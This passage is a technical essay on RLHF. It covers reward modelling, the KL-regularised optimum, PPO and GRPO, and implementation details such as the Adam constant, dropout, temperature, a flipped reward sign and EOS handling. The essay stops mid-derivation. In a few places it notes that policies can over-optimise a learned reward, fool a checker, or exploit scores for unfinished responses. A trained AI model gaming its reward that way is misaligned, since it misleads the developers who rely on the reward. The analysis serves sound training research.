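# Implementation details in RLHF and the theoretical assumptions they satisfy or violate

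## What RLHF optimises and what its theory assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Developers use it when nobody can write down what makes an answer good but people can tell which of two answers is better. In theory, RLHF finds the model that maximises reward minus a penalty for differing from the initial model. Implementations add many small details that are not in this theory, and some of them change what the training optimises. Identifying which ones do requires a more detailed account of the theory.

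### From comparisons to a reward

The standard RLHF pipeline has three steps, which Lambert (2026) illustrates in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on instructions paired with good responses (roughly 10,000 for InstructGPT). Without this step, the model tends to continue a question instead of answering it. For example, it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. Second, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a network that scores each response. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step. Third, the language model generates responses to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts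 the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy π, a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward model usually gives one score to the whole response, so a prompt and its response make up a complete episode.

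The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. For each comparison, with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, training lowers the loss

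−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves it unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. Human comparisons therefore fix the unit of the reward but not its zero point for each prompt.

### The objective and its optimum

The reinforcement learning step maximises

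J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is an average over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The reference policy π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the model that the step starts from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and the coefficient β sets its price. The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy, fitted to a limited stock of responses, and a policy that optimises it hard enough will find responses that score well without being good.

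This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes a few lines. Put both terms under one average, so that J is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which is the average of

log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is not a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one over responses. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence of π from the rescaled distribution, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. The optimum is therefore

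π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to produce either of two responses, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The better response then has weight e² ≈ 7.39 against 1 for the other, so the policy that maximises the objective produces it only 88% of the time. With β = 1, the figure is 73%.

The formula for the optimal policy assumes that the policy can be any distribution. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) use the formula to combine policies from earlier training runs and predict what a new run would produce. They caution that a network with finite capacity and imperfect optimisation may never reach the optimum.

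### How an update works

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training works from samples. The identity ∇π = π · ∇log π turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average over sampled responses:

∇E[r] = E[(r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇log π(y|x)].

The factor ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in weight space that makes response y more likely. It is multiplied by the advantage, which sets the sign and size of the update. Subtracting the baseline b(x), typically an estimate of the average reward for the prompt, makes the gradient estimates less noisy without changing their mean. The mean of b(x) · ∇log π is b(x) times the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always one. This argument requires b to be independent of the sampled response.

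The KL penalty fits into the same formula. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), derives the full gradient by replacing r with r − β log(π/π_ref). Differentiating the penalty produces a second term, because the policy also appears inside the logarithm, but that term averages to zero for the same reason the baseline term does.

Generating responses is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch, commonly up to four. After the first step the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, π_old. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) handles this with the probability ratio ρ_t, the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old. With A_t for the token's advantage, PPO maximises the average over tokens of

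min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ),

where clip replaces a value outside the range with the nearer end of it. The loss in code is the negative of this. A token stops contributing to the gradient in two situations: its advantage is positive and its ratio already exceeds 1 + ε, or its advantage is negative and its ratio is already below 1 − ε. For the baseline, PPO trains a second large network, the value model, which predicts the coming reward at each token.

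Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came out of the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on mathematics, does without the value model. It samples G responses to each prompt and gives every token of response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

It keeps PPO's clipping. Its standard form adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas classical RLHF code subtracts the penalty from the reward.

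A toy policy with one parameter shows how the parts work together. The policy gives a right response with probability 25% and a wrong one with probability 75%, and the parameter is the log-odds of the right response. The example omits the KL penalty. Of four sampled responses, one is right and gets reward 1, and three are wrong and get reward 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the GRPO advantages are 1.73 for the right response and −0.58 for each wrong one. Increasing the parameter raises the log-probability of the right response at a rate of 0.75 and lowers that of the wrong one at a rate of 0.25. The average gradient is therefore (1.73 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.43, and a step of size one raises the probability of the right response from 25% to 34%. Without division by the standard deviation, the gradient would be 0.19 and the new probability 29%.

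The second step uses the same four samples, with ε = 0.2. The right response has a ratio of 0.34 / 0.25 = 1.36, which is above the limit of 1.2, so it adds nothing to the gradient. The wrong responses have a ratio of 0.88 and still contribute. Clipping reduces the gradient from 0.52 to 0.13.

### Six assumptions

These formulas and the theoretical guarantees built on them hold only under certain conditions, six of which come up repeatedly in comparisons of theory with code.

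(1) *The reward has a value for every response the policy can produce.* The optimum requires this because Z(x) sums over every response the reference policy could give. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) states the optimum for any reward function and assumes that true rewards are available for every prompt and response. A learned reward model also returns a number for any text, but the number may be unreliable for text unlike its training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the resulting error, assuming that the policy never produces a response that was impossible under the reward model's training distribution. The gap between the learned and the true objective is then at most C · √L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution,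 and C starts at one and grows as the policy's responses move away from that distribution. If √L is 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, and C is 5, the average reward could be off by as much as 0.5.

(2) *Only reward differences between responses to the same prompt matter.* The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the reward's zero point for each prompt, so the rest of the procedure should not depend on it, and in the derivation it doesn't. Hamidieh and colleagues observe that a reward term which depends only on the prompt vanishes into Z(x), and their method first subtracts each prompt's mean reward. The baseline also removes such a term from the gradient. The scale of the rewards does matter. Doubling all rewards has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, which is why Li, Yi and colleagues can divide their whole objective by the KL coefficient and keep the same solution. GRPO removes the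 scale by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues note that, as a result, the trained policies in their own GRPO runs, which used rewards computed by rule from the text, moved about equally far from the reference whatever the reward.

(3) *Rewards stay within fixed bounds, or their errors have light tails.* Statistical guarantees use this assumption to show that an average over samples lies close to the true average. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the whole sampling error is proportional to the width of the interval each sample can fall in. Large reward errors also distort the optimal policy directly. Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 20β while every other response has reward zero. The response then has weight 10⁻⁶ · e²⁰ ≈ 485, against about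 1 for all the others combined, so the "optimal" policy gives it more than 99% of the time. If β is 0.05, a reward error of one point is enough to cause this. A bound on the reward therefore protects the policy only if it is tight relative to β.

(4) *Samples come from the current policy, or the update reweights them exactly.* The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's own responses. If the samples come from another policy, the exact correction weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio is a product over all the response's tokens, and for long responses it varies too much to use. PPO and GRPO instead apply token ratios separately. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) work out when this is valid. If each token ratio is 1 + δ_t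 with δ_t tiny, the product is approximately one plus the sum of the δ_t, and the gradient of the token-level objective then approximates the gradient of the expected reward for whole responses. The approximation gets worse as responses get longer. If every token is 0.1% more likely under the new policy, a response of 100 tokens has a true ratio of 1.105 and an approximate one of 1.10, while at 1,000 tokens the ratios are 2.72 and 2. Zheng and colleagues trace the gap between the two policies to staleness, from taking several steps per batch, and to numerical disagreement between the program that generates responses and the program that trains on them.

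(5) *The average update is the gradient of the stated objective.* A gradient estimate with this property is called unbiased. Convergence results for stochastic gradient ascent assume it, including one by Li, Yi and colleagues. They prove that, for rewards linear in fixed features, after T steps on n prompts the policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Some departures from this assumption leave the average direction of the update unchanged. In GRPO, the group mean includes the response's own reward, so the baseline is not quite independent of the sample. The algebra in Lambert shows that, before division by the standard deviation, the resulting advantage is (G − 1)/G times one with an independent baseline, where G is the number of responses in the group. This shortens the step but keeps its average direction correct. Other departures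 change the average direction. The KL penalty often causes this, because the software that computes gradients cannot differentiate through the sampling of responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared ways of estimating the penalty and placing it in the reward or the loss, and found only one combination that gave an unbiased gradient.

(6) *Each update is small.* PPO descends from trust-region methods, which guarantee that improving an approximate objective computed from old samples also improves the true one, provided the new policy stays close enough to the old one. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that the approximate objective keeps a gradient of the classical form when a single reward covers a whole response. However, the classical bound on the approximation error can be too loose to be useful for long responses. In *Trust Region Masking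 for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate this bound for a response of 4,096 tokens whose next-token distributions differ by a KL divergence of at most 0.0001. The bound is 1,677, for a reward that cannot exceed 1. Their own best worst-case bound is 8.2, if the divergence over the whole response is also 0.01. That is still too large to be informative for a reward between 0 and 1, though another of their bounds tightens when the divergence is concentrated on a few tokens. PPO's clipping also doesn't make updates small in the required sense. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that clipping does not bound the KL divergence, and a 2020 study by Engstrom and colleagues which found that implementation details mattered more than clipping.

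### Evidence from verifiable rewards

Much of the recent evidence on these devices comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the RLHF training loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic checker. For example, when the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it receives a reward of 1 if the checker finds 77 in the answer field and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the checker runs the submitted function on test cases. Developers use RLVR mainly to train models that reason at length about mathematics and code.

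Such experiments are informative about RLHF for assumptions 4, 5 and 6, because these assumptions concern samples, ratios and gradients, and the same code often serves both methods. However, the errors under assumptions 4 and 6 grow with response length, and reasoning responses can run to thousands of tokens, so a problem that ruins an RLVR run may be barely visible in a run on short chat replies.

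RLVR hardly tests the first three assumptions, which are harder to satisfy with a learned reward model. Its checker gives every response a definite reward of 0 or 1, and it does not become less accurate as the policy drifts, except where the policy learns to fool it. (The setting of Li, Yi and colleagues has true rewards for every response, so in this respect it is closer to RLVR than to the RLHF of their title.) A reward of 0 also means a wrong answer rather than an arbitrary point on a scale. Lambert reports that many RLVR programs switch the KL penalty off. With β = 0 the formula for the optimum no longer applies, and every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, however far it is from the reference. An experiment without the penalty therefore cannot show whether an implementation detail disturbs the balance between reward and penalty.

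### Satisfying an assumption, violating it, or changing the objective

Code satisfies an assumption if the assumed condition holds while the code runs. For example, subtracting the mean reward of the *other* responses to the prompt changes the numbers in the update but not their average, so assumption 5 still holds.

An implementation detail violates an assumption if the condition fails and nothing else in the program makes up for it. Some developers drop from the loss any token whose probability ratio is extreme. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that this leaves the two policies exactly as far apart as before. Assumption 6 is still unmet, and dropping the tokens also changes the direction of the update.

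Sometimes the code optimises a different objective from the stated one, and that objective can also be written down. For example, a program may clip the log-ratio between policy and reference to the range from −τ to τ so that rare samples don't dominate. Tang and colleagues write the resulting objective as the average of r − β · clip(log(π/π_ref), −τ, τ). Its difference from the original objective is an error that more data cannot remove. However, clipping also keeps each sample's contribution within an interval of width 1 + 2βτ, as their sampling guarantee requires. Clipping therefore departs from the original objective but makes assumption 3 usable, so when we judge an implementation detail, we have to specify which assumption we are judging it against.

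Writing down the new objective lets us ask whether anyone would have chosen it. If no such objective is known, we can conclude from theory only that a guarantee is lost, which doesn't show that training gets worse. To test that, we need an ablation, a run that leaves out the implementation detail and changes nothing else.

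## Reproducing OpenAI's 2019 system: an optimiser constant, dropout and a flipped sign

Some departures from the assumptions arise in parts of the code that RLHF papers rarely discuss, such as optimiser settings. Well-documented examples come from OpenAI's 2019 system, one of the first RLHF systems for language models, and from a later attempt to reproduce it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the original system, which trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on summarisation and two style tasks. In the style tasks, the model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and continued it for 24 tokens. People picked the most positive, or the most vividly descriptive, of four continuations. The team trained a reward model on these choices, rescaled its scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses, and ran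 PPO with the usual KL penalty. Using 5,000 human choices per style, they produced models that labellers preferred to the original 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

Ziegler and colleagues also compared PPO with the theoretical optimum on a version of the sentiment task where a classifier supplied the reward. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million episodes, the length of their main runs, PPO still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

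In 2023, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt the system in PyTorch, today's most common framework for training neural networks. They described the work in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, published by Hugging Face, a company that maintains open-source machine-learning software. OpenAI's code used an old version of TensorFlow, Google's framework, and ran only on one type of machine with eight graphics processors. Some of the original data had been lost, so the team used similar datasets instead. Their learning curves for the two style tasks nearly match those of OpenAI's code. They did not reproduce the summarisation results, because training was slow and brittle.

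They saved the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code and trained their own program on them to find out where the two programs differed. Because the data was identical, any difference in the updates had to come from the training code, and the most surprising source was the optimiser.

### The constant in Adam's denominator

Both programs used Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m_t of the gradient and a running average v_t of the squared gradient, with decay rates β₁ and β₂ (unrelated to the KL coefficient β). Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them to m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁^t) and v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂^t), where t counts the steps. PyTorch then changes the weight by

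α · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε),

where α is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the numerator and the denominator by √(1 − β₂^t) gives

PyTorch: α · m̂_t · √(1 − β₂^t) / (√v_t + ε · √(1 − β₂^t)).

TensorFlow uses

TensorFlow: α · m̂_t · √(1 − β₂^t) / (√v_t + ε).

Both versions appear in the paper that introduced Adam, and they differ only in the last term. If ε is 10⁻⁵ and β₂ is 0.999, this term is always 10⁻⁵ in TensorFlow, but in PyTorch it is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ at step 1, 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ at step 100 and 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ at step 1,000.

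Early in training, TensorFlow's version moves weights with small gradients much less than PyTorch's does. At the first step, m̂₁ is the gradient g and √v₁ is 0.032 · |g|, so PyTorch moves the weight by α · g / (|g| + 10⁻⁵) and TensorFlow by α · g / (|g| + 3.2 × 10⁻⁴). A weight with a gradient of 0.001 moves by 99% of the learning rate in PyTorch and 76% in TensorFlow. With a gradient of 10⁻⁵, the figures are 50% and 3%.

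Hugging Face measured the effect after the first two epochs on the saved data, and repeated the test with TensorFlow's formula written into the PyTorch program:

| | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Mean probability ratio | 1.005 | 1.011 | 1.004 |
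| Approximate KL, old to new policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |

With PyTorch's Adam, the approximate KL divergence was about six times larger and clipping was 4.4 times more frequent. Changing the formula removed nearly all the difference, so the constant was the cause.

This matters for assumption 6, that each update is small. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing and the optimiser alone determines how far the weights move. On later steps, clipping acts only on tokens that have already passed the limit, so a token can reach a ratio of 1.81 despite a limit of 1.2.

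The usual diagnostic could easily miss this. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual for the company's current PPO code, advises users to check that the mean ratio stays near 1.0. With PyTorch's Adam, it was 1.01. For tokens drawn from the old policy, the expected ratio is 1 however much the policy has changed, because the new probabilities also sum to one. The variance of the ratio is more informative, and it was seven times larger with PyTorch's Adam than in OpenAI's code.

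The effect on full training runs depended on model size. With the smallest GPT-2, the two versions of Adam performed about equally well. With GPT-2 XL, the largest, PyTorch's version produced spikes in the KL divergence from the reference policy, up to 17.5 in one run. If individual gradients are smaller in the larger network, more of its weights would fall in the range where the two formulas give different results, which may explain the spikes.

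The program was supposed to keep this divergence near 6 by raising β when the divergence was too high and lowering it when it was too low. Ziegler and colleagues had introduced this method to make runs comparable. In their version, β can change by at most 2% per update, so it needs at least 35 updates to double, which is too slow to stop a sudden spike. Changing β also changes the objective during the run, so the formula for the optimum applies only to whatever value β settles on.

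It is less clear that the spikes made the final models worse. Hugging Face interpreted them as a sign of over-optimisation but did not ask people to judge the outputs. A later reproduction shows that high divergence can occur alongside very bad text. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model. Two of their runs with the smallest model ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These runs scored higher on the penalised reward, yet GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries had no spaces between words. The paper does not attribute this to Adam, and the higher penalised reward suggests that the reward model failed instead.

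Current libraries have not returned to TensorFlow's formula. Hugging Face's PPO trainer, now labelled experimental, and its GRPO trainer, documented in *GRPO Trainer*, both default to a PyTorch version of Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸. On the first step, a weight with a gradient of only 10⁻⁷ then moves by 91% of the learning rate. Under TensorFlow's formula with ε = 10⁻⁵, it would move by 0.03%. But the default learning rates are lower than in 2019: 3 × 10⁻⁶ for PPO and 10⁻⁶ for GRPO, against 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ for OpenAI's style tasks. The lower rates limit how far any weight can move on the first step, so the current defaults don't necessarily produce larger updates overall. Anyone who copies a learning rate from an old paper should also check which ε and which formula it was tuned with.

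### Dropout and sampling temperature

Two ordinary settings can break assumption 4, which concerns the policy that the samples come from, before training has changed a single weight.

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass during training. It often helps in supervised learning, and Ziegler and colleagues found a rate of 10% best for their supervised baselines, but they turned it off for PPO. Huang and colleagues explain that the two probabilities in PPO's ratio come from separate passes through the network, which use different random selections of units when dropout is on. A token might have probability 0.30 in the first pass and 0.37 in the second. Its ratio is then 1.23, and if its advantage is positive, PPO discards its gradient as though the policy had already moved too far. Dropout also distorts the KL penalty, because the policy and the reference policy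 give different probabilities even when their weights are identical.

Hugging Face's GRPO trainer uses the dropout setting in the model's configuration unless the user disables dropout. Many recent open-weight models have no dropout by default, so the option to disable it often makes no difference. For a model that does have dropout, the trainer's other defaults hide both symptoms. The trainer takes one update per batch, and in that case it divides each token's probability by a copy of itself, so the ratio is 1 regardless of dropout. It also sets the KL coefficient to zero. But if the model generates responses without dropout and trains with it, the samples still come from a different policy from the one being updated. Another open-source training library, verl, has a setting for overriding the model's configuration, which is mainly used for dropout according to its documentation.

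The sampling temperature T controls how random the generated text is. A network outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the sampler divides the logits by T before converting them to probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues used T = 0.7 for the style tasks, which makes likely tokens more likely. They built this division into the model itself, so the policy and the reference policy in all their formulas are the temperature-adjusted distributions, and assumption 4 holds. Running the trained model at a different temperature therefore gives a different policy from the one that was trained.

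Suppose a programmer divides the logits by 0.7 when sampling but forgets to do so when computing log-probabilities for the update. If the network gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, the sampler produces them 95.8% and 4.2% of the time. An exact correction would weight the rarer token by 0.10 / 0.042 ≈ 2.4. The program applies no such correction, because both the numerator and the denominator of its ratio omit the division by 0.7. The ratio is therefore exactly 1 before the first update, so checking it at that point can reveal dropout but not this error.

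The error also invalidates the argument that a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. If every sample in this example has an advantage of 1, there is nothing to learn, so the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the common token should average zero. Instead it averages 0.958 × 0.1 − 0.042 × 0.9 ≈ 0.06, so training would make the common token more likely. In what it calls an informal test, Hugging Face found that without the division the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated. It gives no figures, so the test supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

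Sampling filters can cause the same mismatch. Top-p sampling, for example, discards the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the sampled distribution differs from the one used in the update. OpenAI's 2019 code sampled from the whole vocabulary. The GRPO trainer also does so by default, at a temperature of 1.0, so dividing the logits by the temperature has no effect. The PPO trainer defaults to 0.7, which makes the division necessary. Even with matching settings, small numerical differences between the sampling and training programs can remain.

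### The flipped sign

The best-known bug in the 2019 project changed what the training optimised, but not the policy, the samples or the size of the updates. Ziegler and colleagues report that someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising the code. That would usually produce incoherent text, they write, "but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty." The model instead wrote fluent text with the content labellers would rate lowest. Labellers on the sentiment task had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening.

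At first sight the second flip should have made the text less fluent, since a KL penalty with the wrong sign rewards departures from the reference policy. The account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole penalised reward, R = r − β · log(π / π_ref). Reversing R gives

−R = −r + β · log(π / π_ref),

which seeks low scores and also pays the policy for moving away from natural language. If the sign of the penalty inside R is reversed as well, the result is

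−(r + β · log(π / π_ref)) = −r − β · log(π / π_ref).

The penalty has now changed sign twice, so it works as intended, while the score has changed sign once. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), supports this reading, describing a model that optimised for negative sentiment "while preserving natural language."

The optimum of this objective is π_ref · exp(−r/β) / Z, which is the intended optimum with the sign of the reward reversed. In the earlier example, the intended optimum gives the better of two responses 88% of the time, and the flipped one gives it 12% of the time. The flipped optimum still weights every response by its probability under the reference policy, which is why the text stayed fluent.

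With only the first flip, no such balance exists. The policy does best by always giving a single response y, for which the KL divergence is −log π_ref(y|x), so the less natural the text, the larger the bonus. If that response has 24 tokens, each with a probability of one in 100,000 under the reference policy, the divergence is 24 × 11.5 = 276. With β = 0.15, the starting value in the style tasks, the bonus is 41, while the reward model's scores initially have a standard deviation of 1. The policy would write gibberish almost regardless of the scores. Even with the correct reward and no KL term, Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

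The flipped run could have satisfied all six assumptions. Its samples could have come from the current policy, and its updates could have been small and unbiased for the wrong objective. The probability ratios and the KL divergence would probably have looked normal. A person reading the samples would have seen the problem immediately, but the researchers were asleep and discovered it only after training had finished. They suggested that labellers should be able to stop a run, as any Toyota worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

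Documentation still differs on the sign of the KL penalty. The worked example in Hugging Face's 2023 account multiplies β by the log-probability under the new policy minus that under the original one, and *adds* the result to the score. As written, this rewards the policy for drifting from the original, although the matching learning curves suggest that the program had the sign right. The manual for the Hugging Face PPO trainer subtracts the same quantity, as Ziegler and colleagues do. A programmer can test for the error without training anything by holding the reward model's score fixed, making a sampled response more likely under the policy than under the reference policy, and checking that the total reward goes down.

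## Which tokens are scored: end markers, cut-off responses and written reasoning

A reward with the correct sign can still be read from the wrong token. A reward model computes a number at every token, but its training uses only the number at the EOS token that ends the response, so human comparisons don't constrain the others. If a response has no EOS token, for example because generation stopped at a length limit, its reward is undefined. This violates Assumption 1, that every response the policy can produce has a reward.

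### A fixed score for responses that do not end

Huang and colleagues give the fullest public account of this problem in RLHF. They reproduced a 2020 OpenAI system by Stiennon and colleagues that wrote TL;DRs, the short summaries that Reddit users add to long posts. They trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size. In each run they fine-tuned the model on 116,722 posts with human-written summaries, trained a reward model on 92,858 comparisons, and ran PPO for a million episodes with β = 0.05. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from their best 6.9B model to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

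The smallest models give weaker evidence. From smallest to largest, the reward models predicted the human choice in 63%, 67% and 69% of held-out comparisons. They agreed with the judge, GPT-3.5, in about 40%, 73% and 77% of cases, so the 1B reward model disagreed with it more often than not.

The paper prints the numbers that a 1B reward model computed along one summary. These are the last five:

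| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Only the 0.65 is a reward. Huang and colleagues found that the numbers at earlier tokens were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined. A program that cut this summary off after "leave" and used the last number would record a reward of −4.63, although nobody trained the reward model to produce a meaningful value there.

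Their remedy, which they call the "EOS trick", is to always sample 53 tokens, the length of the longest human-written summary, even if the policy produces an EOS token earlier. The program then replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding and scores the result with the reward model. If there is no EOS token, the reward is −1. Huang and colleagues inferred that Stiennon and colleagues did the same, because the original model's summaries always ended within the limit and Ziegler and colleagues had described a similar procedure.

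This rule gives every response a reward, so assumption 1 holds, but it changes the objective. Summaries that end within 53 tokens get the reward model's score, and all others get −1. The comparison data include summaries of up to 169 tokens, so people may well have preferred some summaries that would get −1 under this rule.

### Where the zero point matters

The number −1 has meaning only on a fixed scale. In theory the scale's zero point doesn't matter (assumption 2), so reward model training doesn't set it. The average validation score had a standard deviation of 2.4 across the four seeds of the 2.8B reward model, presumably before any correction.

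Huang and colleagues corrected it with a step from the 2020 system. After training the reward model, they computed its average score on the human-written summaries and subtracted that average from every score. A score of −1 then means one point below the average for human-written summaries.

Sample scores from the paper show how the rule works out on two posts, one about a relationship and the other about a mother's loud television. The 6.9B reward model scored outputs of the 1B models:

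| Summary | Relationship post | Television post |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, before PPO | −3.42 | −3.99 |
| Model after PPO | 2.87 | 1.33 |
| Human-written | −1.66 | 1.34 |
| Pretrained model, no EOS token | −6.72 | −7.42 |

If the fine-tuned model had never ended its summaries, its reward would have risen from −3.42 to −1 on the first post and from −3.99 to −1 on the second. The human-written summary of the relationship post also scores below −1. The pretrained model's text on that post repeats itself and breaks off at "You're in a", but the rule would rank it above both the human-written summary and the fine-tuned model's.

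In these examples, the rule penalizes the unfinished texts less than the reward model's own scores of −6.72 and −7.42 would. But the reward model wasn't trained to score unfinished texts, so without the constant, a policy could learn to exploit its scores for them. The question mark in the earlier example scored 0.24, only 0.41 less than the EOS token after it, so a policy that omitted just the EOS token would lose little reward.

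The rule can therefore encourage responses without an EOS token early in training and discourage them later. Suppose summaries of a post average −3.4 at the start and the baseline has learned this. A response without an EOS token scores −1, so its advantage is 2.4 and PPO makes it more likely. The optimum, however, depends on the best summaries the policy could write rather than the average one. With β = 0.05, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by e²⁰, or about 500 million. Even if the reference policy writes a summary scoring 0 only once in a thousand attempts and otherwise never produces an EOS token, the optimal policy produces one almost every time.

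Huang and colleagues report that their final models learned to end their summaries. The fine-tuned models had already learned to stop, so there were probably few unfinished responses early in PPO training, when the rule would have favoured them. By the end, typical scores were well above −1. The paper's PPO ablation tests reward whitening, not this rule, so it is unclear how much the −1 contributed.

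A different zero point could have changed the outcome. If all the scores in the table were four points lower, the PPO model's summary of the relationship post would score −1.13, which is worse than the −1 for never ending. The rule makes assumption 1 true but violates assumption 2. Centring only partly fixes this, because it sets one constant for all posts, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a separate constant free for each post. If every plausible summary of a post scores below −1, the policy still gets a higher reward for running on.

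A programmer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward model's score for the unfinished response. Adding a constant to every score would then change nothing, so assumption 2 would hold again. However, the reward would once more depend on scores that the reward model was not trained to produce.

### When padding and EOS share a token

The EOS rule is useful only if the policy sometimes produces an EOS token, and a common programming shortcut can prevent this. Programs add padding tokens to the shorter texts in a batch so that all have the same length, and they leave these tokens out of the loss. Many programmers reuse the EOS token for padding. Leaving out the padding then also removes the real EOS token at the end of each example from the loss, so fine-tuning never trains the model to stop after a summary.

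Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way often keeps writing without stopping, which could worsen RLHF models' tendency to write long responses. They used a separate padding token throughout and don't report a run with the shared token, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the mechanism follows directly from the code.

PPO with the −1 rule may be unable to repair the damage. If none of the sampled responses end, they all receive −1. The baseline soon predicts −1, so every advantage is zero (leaving aside the KL penalty) and the policy learns nothing about stopping.

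Using the same token for padding and EOS can also change which score the program takes as the reward. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and takes the score one position before it, which is normally the score at the EOS token. If the two tokens are the same, the code finds the EOS token first and takes the score at the last word or punctuation mark. In the summary above, the reward would be 0.24 instead of 0.65. This does no harm in itself if the reward model was trained to give its score at that position, but the reward then no longer depends on whether the response ended, so it provides no incentive to stop. If the reward model was trained with separate tokens and is then used with a shared one, every score comes from a position it wasn't trained to score.

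### Responses that run out of room

In RLVR, a response that hits the length limit still has a defined reward, because the checker gives 0 to a response with no final answer. But this 0 may not reflect the quality of the reasoning. A sound solution that needed 200 more tokens gets the same reward as a wrong one, and the update makes all its steps less likely.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that modifies GRPO, either filters cut-off responses out of the loss or replaces the abrupt drop in their reward with a gradual one. Both methods change the objective, and a short calculation shows how filtering does so.

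For a given prompt, let q be the probability that a response ends in time, and m the average reward of the responses that do. If cut-off responses get 0, the expected reward is q · m, and its gradient is

q · ∇m + m · ∇q.

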